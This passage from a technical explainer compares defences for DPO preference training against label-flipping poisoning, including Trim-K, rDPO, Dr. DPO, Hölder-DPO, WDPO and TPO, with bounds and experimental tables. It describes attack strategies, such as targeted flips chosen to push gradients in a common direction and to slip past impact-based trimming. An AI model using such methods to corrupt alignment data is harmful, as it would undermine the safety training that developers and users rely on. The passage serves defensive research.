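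Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, K = 50, the top 50 pairs all score 1.5, and the next highest scores 0.6. Removing the top 50 shifts the gradient on clean data by at most (50 × 0.6 + 50 × 1.5)/1,000, or 0.105. After removal, an attack can still shift the gradient by at most 50 × 0.6/950, or about 0.032. Plain DPO removes nothing, so it causes no such shift on clean data. In its worst case, an attacker flips the top 50 pairs and they all push in the same direction, which shifts the gradient by 50 × 1.5/1,000, or 0.075.

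So the bound with the defence is 0.137, nearly twice the worst case without it. Other numbers wouldn't bring it below the undefended worst case, $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, because that is one of the terms in the limit on the harm the defence does on clean data. The closed-form bound limits the damage under every attack within the budget, but we can't use it to show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't guarantee an improvement on plain DPO for every attack.

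Trimming can still help, because the limit on the clean-data cost is pessimistic. It assumes that the removed pairs all have full-strength gradients in one direction and that the kept pairs' gradients all point the opposite way. The true cost depends on how far the average gradient of the kept pairs is from the average for the whole dataset, and is zero if the two are equal. In the example, Trim-K beats the undefended worst case if its true clean-data cost is below 0.075 − 0.032 = 0.043, about 41% of the limit. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, which halves the limit to 0.053. For the cost to fall below 0.043, the removed pairs' gradients must also partly cancel out or resemble those of the kept pairs. A developer can't check directly whether the cost is that low, because the calculation requires the honest labels.

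The comparison also depends on what the attacker does. If the attacker leaves the top 50 pairs alone and flips 50 with a score of 0.6, Trim-K removes none of the flips. Those flips could shift the gradient by 0.030 without the defence and 0.032 with it, because they make up a larger share of the trimmed dataset. Trim-K lowers the largest shift any attack can cause from 0.075 to 0.032, but it makes this attack slightly stronger and discards 50 honest pairs.

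### From the gradient to the finished model

A small error in the gradient can move the model a long way if the loss is nearly flat. Yang and colleagues prove that the distance between the defended model's weights and those of a model trained on clean data is at most the total gradient error divided by $\mu$, a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The KL divergence between the two models is at most half the square of that distance. The proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region around the reference policy, because the curvature can approach zero far from that policy.

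These limits are too loose to predict how a model will behave. Their main experiment uses 384 features and $\beta = 1$. The squared length of $v$ is at most 4, so its average squared component in the flattest of the 384 directions is at most about 0.01. The shape of the DPO loss reduces this by at least a factor of four, so $\mu$ is at most 0.0026. With a gradient error of only 0.01, the limits would allow the weights to move by about 4 and the KL to reach about 7, but the largest distance they measured for any of their defences was 0.335.

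Regularisation raises the curvature by $\lambda$, which is 0.001 in this experiment. That is a substantial addition to 0.0026, but it also increases the utility lost on clean data. Training on clean data moves the weights about 20 units from the reference policy's weights, and at that distance the penalty pulls them back with a gradient of 0.001 × 20, or 0.02.

### Three attacks on Reddit comparisons

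In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a public collection of comparisons drawn from Reddit. They used a small frozen text-embedding network, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each prompt and response into 384 features, so DPO trained only 384 weights. For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, they compared the models' probabilities over a list of 100 responses. Their candidate-set KL takes $p$ from the clean-trained model and $q$ from the model under test. This reverses the order given earlier, but the two-response examples there have almost the same values in either order.

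Each attack flipped 48,000 labels, or 30% of the data, which the researchers describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. One attack flips pairs at random, and the top-impact attack flips those with the highest scores. The targeted attack is meant to produce a policy as far from the reference policy as the clean-trained one, but in the opposite direction. The researchers gave the defences the true number of flips as K.

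| Training method | No attack, K = 0 | No attack, K = 48,000 | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
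| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | Not reported | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K's best result is against the top-impact attack, where it cuts the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This test is about as favourable to Trim-K as possible, because the attacker and the defence use the same ranking. Trim-K therefore removes every flipped pair and trains on the same data it would have kept without an attack. The remaining 0.018 comes entirely from removing those pairs, and would be the same if their labels had not been flipped. By the same reasoning, regularised Trim-K's distance on clean data is 0.080. Soft-Trim-K only reduces the distance to 0.064, because the top pairs, all mislabelled, keep 38% of their weight.

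On clean data the order reverses. With K set at 30% and no attack, Trim-K reduces utility by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007, because Soft-Trim-K keeps some weight on the top pairs, which are all clean. That remaining weight is a disadvantage when the top pairs are all poisoned.

When labels are flipped at random, a pair's score is unrelated to its chance of being wrong. About 30% of the pairs that Trim-K removes are flipped, the same share as in the whole dataset, so the data it keeps is no cleaner. Both defences end slightly closer to the clean-trained model than plain DPO does, but Trim-K's gain of 0.002 is smaller than the standard deviation of its results over ten runs (0.003), so it may well be noise.

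### Why trimming made the targeted attack worse

Against the targeted attack, both unregularised defences did worse than no defence. Trim-K removed only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs (42%), along with 27,768 honest pairs. Trimming reduced the flipped share of the data only from 30% to 25%.

The attack could succeed with lower-scoring pairs because the direction of each gradient shift matters as well as its length. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues give a limit on how far a set of flips can move the total gradient. If each flip has an impact of 1, 100 flips can move it by at most 10 when the shifts are all at right angles to one another, but by 100 when they all point the same way. An impact score measures only length, so medium-scoring pairs with shifts in similar directions can do more damage than high-scoring pairs with shifts that partly cancel out. On SHP, the targeted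 attack moved plain DPO almost twice as far as the top-impact attack did.

Trim-K missed 58% of the flips, which explains why it didn't stop the attack, but not why it made matters worse. The 42% it removed accounted for 59% of the attack's summed impact. Even after allowing for the smaller dataset, the attack's average impact per pair fell by about 41%. Yet the model ended up further from the clean-trained one, so the loss of honest pairs must have outweighed this reduction. Trim-K removed a quarter of the honest pairs, the ones that most strongly counteracted the attack. High-scoring pairs also contribute most to the curvature of the loss, so removing them probably left a flatter loss, on which the remaining flips could shift the weights further.

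Statisticians have long known about this problem in regression, where a data point with unusual inputs has high leverage, meaning that it can pull the fitted line a long way. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) reviews methods that down-weight points for high leverage alone. These methods also down-weight "good" leverage points, which fit the pattern of the other data, so they use the data less efficiently. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (Valdora and Yohai, 2026) adds that the weights can make an estimate less robust. If they practically eliminate good high-leverage points, outliers with low leverage gain influence. That matches what seems to have happened under the targeted attack.

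Valdora and Yohai nonetheless keep such weights for one type of model, logistic regression, because earlier work found them necessary there. Log-linear DPO is a form of logistic regression on the feature differences, so the statistical literature supports some down-weighting by impact, though according to the same literature it can backfire in this way.

### How much of the benefit comes from regularisation

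Regularised Trim-K reached 0.118 under the targeted attack, a large improvement on the 0.289 of plain DPO. Most of the credit belongs to the penalty, which reached 0.130 without any trimming. Of the total improvement, about 93% came from regularisation and 7% from also removing the riskiest pairs. (Modified training losses that discard no pairs ranged from 0.103 to 1.079 under the same attack.)

The penalty protects against the targeted attack, but it moves the model by 0.069 on clean data, almost four times as much as Trim-K with K at 30%. It also made the result worse under random flips, where plain DPO ended at 0.041 and regularised DPO at 0.087. It helps under the targeted attack because the flips push the model far past the reference policy in the wrong direction, and the penalty resists large moves of any kind.

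To test whether the ranking mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed 48,000 pairs at random from those with a score above zero, repeating this ten times for each attack. Random removal left the model further from the clean-trained model than removal by score did, by 0.009 under the targeted attack and 0.028 under the top-impact attack. Removal by score ended closer in all ten trials of each attack, so the ranking carries some useful information.

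These figures also show how much of trimming's small contribution depends on the ranking. Under the targeted attack, the penalty alone reached 0.130, the penalty with random removal about 0.127, and the penalty with removal by score 0.118. A quarter of the extra gain came from removing data of any sort. This is probably because the penalty stays the same size while the remaining pairs exert less pull against it. The random control spared 35,256 pairs with an impact score of exactly zero, which don't affect training at all. (The embedding network reads at most 256 tokens, so long prompts may have cut off both responses and left identical features.)

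On clean data and under random flips, removing pairs at random did better than removing those with the highest scores. With the penalty in place, discarding a random 30% of the clean data added roughly 0.003 to the distance, while discarding the highest-scoring 30% added about 0.011.

### Risky pairs are often informative

Losing those pairs hurts utility so much because the pairs that can mislead the model most are also the ones it can learn the most from. A pair's contribution to the curvature of the loss, which measures how much information the data provides about the right weights, grows with the square of its feature difference. At the same margin, a pair with an impact score of 1.5 contributes about six times as much as one with a score of 0.6.

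Researchers use this to spend less on annotation. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects comparisons that maximise the determinant of the information matrix, a standard measure of how precisely a model's weights can be estimated from a dataset. This favours pairs with large feature differences, as long as the differences don't all point in the same direction. A developer who used such a method to choose which comparisons to buy and then applied Trim-K could discard some of the most useful ones.

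It is less certain that high-impact pairs are equally valuable to a full language model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and that the big gaps in quality commonly thought to help DPO do so mainly because they tend to come with better preferred responses. A gap in quality is also not the same as a difference in features. Two excellent answers that take different approaches can have a high impact score, while a correct calculation and one with a single wrong digit may score near zero.

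A more selective rule would account for how much similar data there is. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees which one is preferred, while an attacker flips up to C of the labels. Their method gives each comparison the weight $\min(1, \alpha/u)$, where $u$ measures how uncertain the model is in the direction of the feature difference, and $\alpha$ is a threshold. Ignoring constants, if the feature difference has length 1, $u$ is about 0.05 after 400 similar comparisons and 0.5 after only four. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first comparison keeps its full weight and the second gets a weight of 0.2, whereas Trim-K would treat the two alike.

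Di and colleagues measure the result by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret over $T$ rounds with $d$ features grows as $d\sqrt{T} + dC$. The first term is present even without an attacker and the second comes from the flips, so the sum resembles the error split for Trim-K. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. So if C is known, down-weighting needn't reduce the rate of learning from honest data.

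That result doesn't transfer directly to DPO, because the learner in that setting chooses which comparisons to make and can collect more on subjects where it has little data. A developer with a fixed dataset can't do this. The rule also gives little weight to an honest preference that few other pairs express.

### Smaller attacks and other datasets

The 30% attack is far larger than the budgets in most of the poisoning studies described earlier, which often needed 5% or less. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the targeted attack at four budgets on samples of 6,000 pairs from SHP, HH-RLHF (comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback (responses rated by another AI model). The table shows averages over three runs, with K set to the true number of flips. The distance covers only the two responses in each held-out pair, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for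 lists of 100.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Trim-K | Regularised DPO | Regularised Trim-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| SHP | 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
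| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without regularisation never beat plain DPO here, and tied with it only once. Soft-Trim-K fell between the two in every row except HH-RLHF with 5% of labels flipped, where it beat plain DPO by 0.001. Regularisation helped at 20% and 30%, but trimming added little to it. On UltraFeedback at 20%, regularisation alone reached 0.030, and also removing the riskiest pairs lowered this to 0.029.

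At a budget of 5%, the regularised methods ended two to three times as far from the clean-trained model as plain DPO did. The attack was too weak at that budget to justify the regularisation penalty. Its flips fell about 70% short of the gradient shift the attacker wanted, compared with 10–17% short at the 30% budget.

Small attacks could still be harmful. This attack tries to change the whole policy, and the distance is averaged over all kinds of subjects, so it would hardly change if an attack succeeded on one narrow subject. Yang and colleagues did not test a narrow attack, so their sweep doesn't show whether Trim-K would have stopped the 0.3% attack on a safety reward model, which the loss and spectral filters failed to stop.

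### When the shift changes during training

In a model that learns its own features, a flip no longer shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The shift becomes

$$\beta\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

which depends on the model's current weights. Swapping the responses still leaves its length unchanged at any given moment, so the developer can still compute a score without trusting the label. But a ranking made before training may be out of date by the end, and the proofs for log-linear policies no longer apply.

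Yang and colleagues tried this on a very small neural network, which passes 32 features from the frozen embedding network through a hidden layer of eight units and has 272 trainable weights. They trained it on 6,000 SHP pairs after a targeted attack had flipped 30% of the labels, and ranked the pairs once at the start. The results, again over lists of 100 responses, followed the earlier pattern. Plain DPO ended at 0.213, Trim-K at 0.297 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.241. Regularised DPO reached 0.141, and adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.115. With K at 30% and no attack, Trim-K worsened the result by 0.049 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.013.

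Trimming reduced the distance by 19% beyond regularisation alone here, compared with 9% in the log-linear experiment. With only three runs, this is weak evidence that trimming works better on more flexible models. The initial ranking placed 41% of the flipped pairs in the top K, almost the same as before.

Recomputing the scores every 500 steps, for 20 rounds in total, helped a little. Regularised Trim-K improved from 0.115 to 0.106, while unregularised Trim-K improved only from 0.297 to 0.294 and remained worse than no defence. For a full language model, each round would require a gradient for every pair, which takes about as much computation as one training pass through the dataset. Developers often run DPO for only a few passes, so frequent rescoring could take several times as much computation as the training itself.

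A developer could instead score the pairs with a cheap frozen network and then train a full language model on what remains. The scores would then no longer equal the shifts that label flips cause in the trained model, and the experiments don't test how close they would be. Yang and colleagues didn't train a full language model or have any of their models write text, so their results don't show whether people would like a defended model's answers. Their guarantee covers only label flips, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who injects new pairs and can write responses similar enough to stay below the cutoff.

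## Can a modified training loss resist poisoning without discarding data?

Trim-K discards useful information because it selects pairs for removal before training and without using their labels. A modified loss can keep every pair and change how much each one influences training. In plain DPO, that influence is set by the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is largest when the label contradicts the model's preference. Most robust versions of DPO replace this weight with a different function, which may reduce the influence of flipped labels but also applies to honest pairs.

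### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is the assumed chance of a flip and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ is the DPO loss on one pair, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This loss, which practitioners call conservative DPO, pulls on the margin $m$ with strength $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which is DPO's pull minus a constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the pull reaches zero at a margin of 0.85 and turns negative beyond it, so the model never becomes very confident about a single label.

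*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that label smoothing adds to the bias caused by random flips instead of removing it. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and 30% of the labels flip at random. The data then favours A by 58 to 42, and plain DPO learns that split. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ shrinks A's lead further, to about 53 to 47.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

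Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, rDPO, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, take a pair whose honest label has margin $m$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is intact, and with probability $\varepsilon$ a flip has turned the margin into $-m$. The average loss is

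$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\ell(-m)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m) - \varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

The two $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. The loss averaged over the flips therefore equals the plain DPO loss on honest labels. The proof assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability and that the developer knows that probability. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation.

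The pull of a pair under rDPO is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the added constant is 0.75. A pair at zero margin therefore has a pull of 1.25, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and as the model fits the pair, the pull tends to 0.75 instead of zero. The constant corrects the bias because honest labels outnumber flipped ones by seven to three, so it adds an average of (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.75 = 0.3 per pair in the honest direction, which is the amount the random flips take away.

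The correction holds only on average, and each flipped label does more damage than under plain DPO. Flipping a label changes the pair's signed weight in the gradient by 1 under plain DPO and by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO, or 2.5 when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The variance caused by random flips is then 6.25 times as large. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ also appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the estimation error for log-linear policies, which grows as $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ pairs. Keeping that bound at its noise-free level would take about six times as many pairs at a flip rate of 30%, and a hundred times as many at 45%.

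Random flips tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but an attacker picks flips that push in the same direction, and rDPO makes each of them 2.5 times as strong.

If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ too high, rDPO also exaggerates real majorities. In effect, it converts an observed share $q$ into $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this correctly turns 58% back into 70% if 30% of labels were flipped, but turns a real 70% majority into 100% if none were.

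### Reducing the pull of contradicted labels

Other losses give a preference pair less weight when its label strongly contradicts the model, whereas plain DPO gives it more. The developer doesn't have to supply a flip rate, but must choose how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, use the pull

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

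where $\alpha \ge 1$ sets how cautious the method is. With $\alpha = 10$, the pull is 0.99 at zero margin, falls to 0.46 at a margin of −3, and levels off at 0.33. A flipped label therefore loses influence but never all of it. To deal with the rest, ROPO alternates between training and removing a chosen share of the pairs with the highest loss, and it generates new responses to make up for the prompts it has dropped. So ROPO doesn't avoid discarding data.

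Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with three datasets. Its win rate fell by at most 4%, even with 40% artificial noise. That is a good result against random noise, but it reflects the whole procedure, not just the loss. The drop is also measured against ROPO's own win rate, so it doesn't show how ROPO compares with plain DPO on clean data.

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, weights each pair by how well the model already fits it. The loss is

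$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

The method multiplies each pair's DPO pull by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ and divides it by the average of that quantity over the data. With $\beta' = 1$, a pair with a margin of 3 gets about twenty times the weight of a pair with a margin of −3. DPO alone pulls harder on the contradicted pair by the same factor, so the two end up with equal pull. A larger $\beta'$ brings the method closer to plain DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues report improvements on sentiment and dialogue tasks, both with and without added noise.

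### Hölder-DPO and redescending losses

Statisticians call an estimation method redescending if a data point loses all its influence once it is extreme enough. For preference data, this means a pair's effect on the trained model tends to zero as its label contradicts the model more strongly. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, a loss designed to have this property.

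Their proof uses the influence function, which measures how quickly the trained weights start to move as the share of flipped pairs rises from zero. For DPO, this speed is proportional to the average gradient of the flipped pairs. As $m$ falls towards minus infinity, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in that gradient tends to 1, so the influence doesn't disappear. Hölder-DPO multiplies the gradient by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number the developer chooses. This factor tends to zero in the same limit, so the product does too if the rest of the gradient is bounded.

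The loss that they minimise in practice is, for one pair,

$$\gamma\,\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma} - (1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^{\gamma}$$

Differentiating the loss gives a pull of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(m)^\gamma\,\sigma(-m)^2$. At the default $\gamma = 2$, the pull is 0.375 at zero margin and 0.012 at a margin of −3.

Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that aren't redescending, but this is hard to reconcile with its formula. With $\beta' = 1$, a contradicted pair's pull is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ divided by an average over the data, which also tends to zero if the model fits a fair share of the other pairs. Minimising the Dr. DPO loss is equivalent to maximising the average of $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, which the second term of the Hölder-DPO loss also does if $\gamma = 1/\beta'$. The two methods are therefore closely related, and evidence about one is relevant to the other.

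The guarantee for Hölder-DPO relies on an influence function, which describes what happens when the poisoned share is very small. To extend the argument to heavy noise, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a model close to the clean solution gives flipped labels almost no probability. This assumption fails for close comparisons. If the honest margin $m$ is 0.1, a flip lowers $\sigma(m)^2$ only from 0.28 to 0.23, so the flipped label keeps about four-fifths of the honest label's weight.

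The model also has to get close to the clean solution first. At the start of training, flipped and honest pairs influence the model equally. If enough flips agree with one another, the model may fit them early. The honest pairs then contradict what the model has learned, and the loss begins to down-weight them.

Hölder-DPO also estimates what share of the labels is wrong. Write $s = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the trained model gives to each label. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the clean share, in a slightly rearranged form, as

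$$\frac{\text{mean}(s)\times\text{mean}(s^\gamma)}{\text{mean}(s^{1+\gamma})}$$

If the model gives 70% of the labels a probability near 1 and the rest a probability near zero, all three means are about 0.7, and so is the estimate, which implies that 30% of the labels are wrong. The pairs with the lowest $s$ are suspected of being mislabeled. The developer needs only the trained model's probabilities, not clean data.

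But the estimate can't distinguish errors from disagreement. The labels would favour A by 70 to 30 if everybody preferred A and 30% of the labels were flipped, or if 30% of people sincerely preferred B and nobody made a mistake. Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of Anthropic's HH data is contaminated, but some of that is probably disagreement, or pairs in which neither response is clearly better.

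### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst dataset within a set distance of the observed one, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. It introduces two methods. KLDPO measures distance with the KL divergence, and WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

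According to the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a KL limit reweights the existing examples, while a Wasserstein limit allows examples to move to nearby ones. The survey warns that guarding against the worst case in this way can reduce average utility. These methods are meant for cases where the people who use a model differ from those who supplied the data. The worst case gives more weight to pairs with high loss, and in a poisoned dataset some of those pairs have flipped labels. Dr. DPO comes from the same theory but gives high-loss pairs less weight. Yang and colleagues note that its formula is a soft minimum of the losses rather than a worst case.

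Some researchers apply the worst case to the labels alone. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the labels are the main source of lasting uncertainty, because people disagree and are inconsistent however much data the developer collects. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, cover shifts in user groups and prompts too, but have a separate component for labels. It lets an imaginary opponent flip each label with probability up to $\rho$. The worst-case loss then has a simple form:

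$$\ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0)$$

Under TPO, the pull is $\sigma(-m) - \rho$ when the margin is positive, as with label smoothing, and the same as under plain DPO when the margin is negative. Each pair therefore has a finite target margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.2 when $\rho = 0.1$. This limits how confidently the model can learn any label, whether flipped or honest. But TPO doesn't reduce the pull of a label that contradicts the model.

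### What each loss learns from honest disagreement

The pulls also determine what a model learns when people disagree. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and 70% prefer A. The table shows the probability of preferring A at which the pulls balance, first with honest labels and then after 30% of the labels flip at random. The settings are $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for label smoothing and rDPO, $\alpha = 10$ for ROPO, $\beta' = 1$ for Dr. DPO, $\gamma = 2$ for Hölder-DPO and $\rho = 0.1$ for TPO's label component. The figures for Dr. DPO's pull omit the division by the dataset average.

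| Loss | Pull at margin 3 | Pull at margin 0 | Pull at margin −3 | Learned from honest labels (70% for A) | Learned after random flips (58% for A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 70% | 58% |
| Label smoothing | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 58% | 53% |
| rDPO | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 100% | 70% |
| ROPO (loss only) | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 94% | 82% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
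| Hölder-DPO | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| TPO (labels only) | −0.05 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.95 | 63% | 52% |

A value of 100% means that the pulls never balance, so the margin keeps growing throughout training. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO reach 100% at these settings because a label for A and a label for B pull equally hard at any margin, and there are more labels for A. This is useful if the labels for B are errors, but it erases the minority's view if they are sincere.

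In the same example, an attacker who flips 40 of the 70 labels that favour A leaves 30 for A and 70 for B. Plain DPO then learns a 70% preference for B, while rDPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO all move that preference towards 100%. Label smoothing and TPO learn a weaker preference for B than plain DPO does, but they also learn weaker preferences from unpoisoned labels.

### The same attacks on four losses

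Yang and colleagues compared rDPO, Dr. DPO, WDPO and KLDPO in their main experiment on SHP, with the same three 30% attacks they used to test Trim-K. The table again shows candidate-set KL.

| Training loss | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
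| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Under random flips, rDPO ends about a quarter as far from the clean-trained model as plain DPO does. Its correction is designed for random flips, and the researchers gave it the true flip rate. For the test without an attack, they set $\varepsilon$ to zero, which turns rDPO into plain DPO, so its score of zero there doesn't show how much the correction would harm a model trained on clean data. A developer who feared an attack and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 on clean data would see some of the exaggeration shown in the previous table.

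Under the targeted attack, rDPO ends almost four times as far away as plain DPO. The attacker chose the flips to push in a common direction, so they are no longer independent. The correction still assumes that honest labels outnumber flipped ones by seven to three in every direction, so it strengthens whatever the attacked data favours. The weights of the rDPO and Dr. DPO models ended 54 to 58 units from those of the clean-trained model, compared with 30.7 for plain DPO. The attacker's target was about 40 units away, so both defences moved the model further than the attacker intended.

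Dr. DPO fails for a related reason. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model fits easily. Yang and colleagues point out that if those are the attacked pairs, Dr. DPO favours them and treats the honest pairs that oppose them as noise. It also did worse than plain DPO under random flips, the problem it was designed for. It lost almost no performance on clean data here, which is better than the 70–30 example would suggest. That example assumes opposing labels on the same two responses, and most preference datasets probably contain few of those.

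WDPO and KLDPO have nearly the same distance in every column because they limit how much the model learns from any data. In this experiment, WDPO adds the penalty

$$2\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)^2\big]\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

with $\rho = 0.01$. This is another penalty on distance from the reference policy. At zero margin, it is ten times as strong as the quadratic penalty in regularised DPO, although it weakens as the model fits the pairs. That would explain why WDPO did slightly better than regularised DPO under the targeted attack (0.103 against 0.130) and worse on clean data (0.096 against 0.069).

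KLDPO gets a similar result by giving the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss. A pair whose loss is 0.1 above its batch's average gets 7.4 times the normal weight, and one that is 0.1 below gets 0.14 times. Whenever the model becomes more confident in one direction, the pairs that oppose it gain weight and counteract the shift. This probably also keeps the model close to the reference policy.

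WDPO and KLDPO are stable, but even on clean data they end more than twice as far from the clean-trained model as plain DPO does after 30% of its labels are flipped at random. Neither does better than no defence except under the two deliberate attacks. Against the top-impact attack, both are still far behind Trim-K's 0.018. The targeted result comes from one attack on one dataset, so the small differences between WDPO, KLDPO and regularised DPO may not hold for other attacks or datasets.

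### Flip experiments on a language model

Yang and colleagues trained only the weights on fixed features, whereas Jian and Yang ran label-flipping experiments on a language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model completed short social media texts, and a reward model's scores for anger and fear determined which of two completions was preferred. Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, attacking either random pairs or those with the largest reward gaps, and measured accuracy on clean test pairs. They used only TPO's label component in these tests.

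Accuracy fell for every method as the share of flipped pairs rose. Under random flips, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat plain DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the flipped pairs were those with the largest gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO was the most accurate at higher ones. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO's limit on large margins stops the model from becoming too confident about the flipped pairs.

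Dr. DPO does better here than in the SHP experiment, perhaps because this attack is less harmful to it. Flipping the clearest comparisons produces labels that strongly contradict a partly trained model, and these are the easiest flips for Dr. DPO to ignore. An attacker who wants the flips to support one another can choose less obvious pairs. The researchers also tuned each method on clean validation data, as a developer who didn't expect an attack might. The highest flip-rate setting they tried for rDPO was 20%, which was too low for the heavier attacks.

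In a separate comparison without poison, the robust losses had mixed effects. The table gives accuracy on test pairs from the training distribution, on average and for the worst of six groups of similar pairs. The last column gives the average score on six general benchmarks after the researchers trained the LLaMA model on UltraFeedback instead. This comparison uses TPO with all three components.

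| Training loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B, average | LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B, general benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 86.9% | 77.8% | 88.8% | 86.2% | 28.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8% | 81.4% | 84.2% | 81.0% | 29.0 |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.1% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 28.0 |
| TPO | 87.0% | 85.1% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 28.8 |

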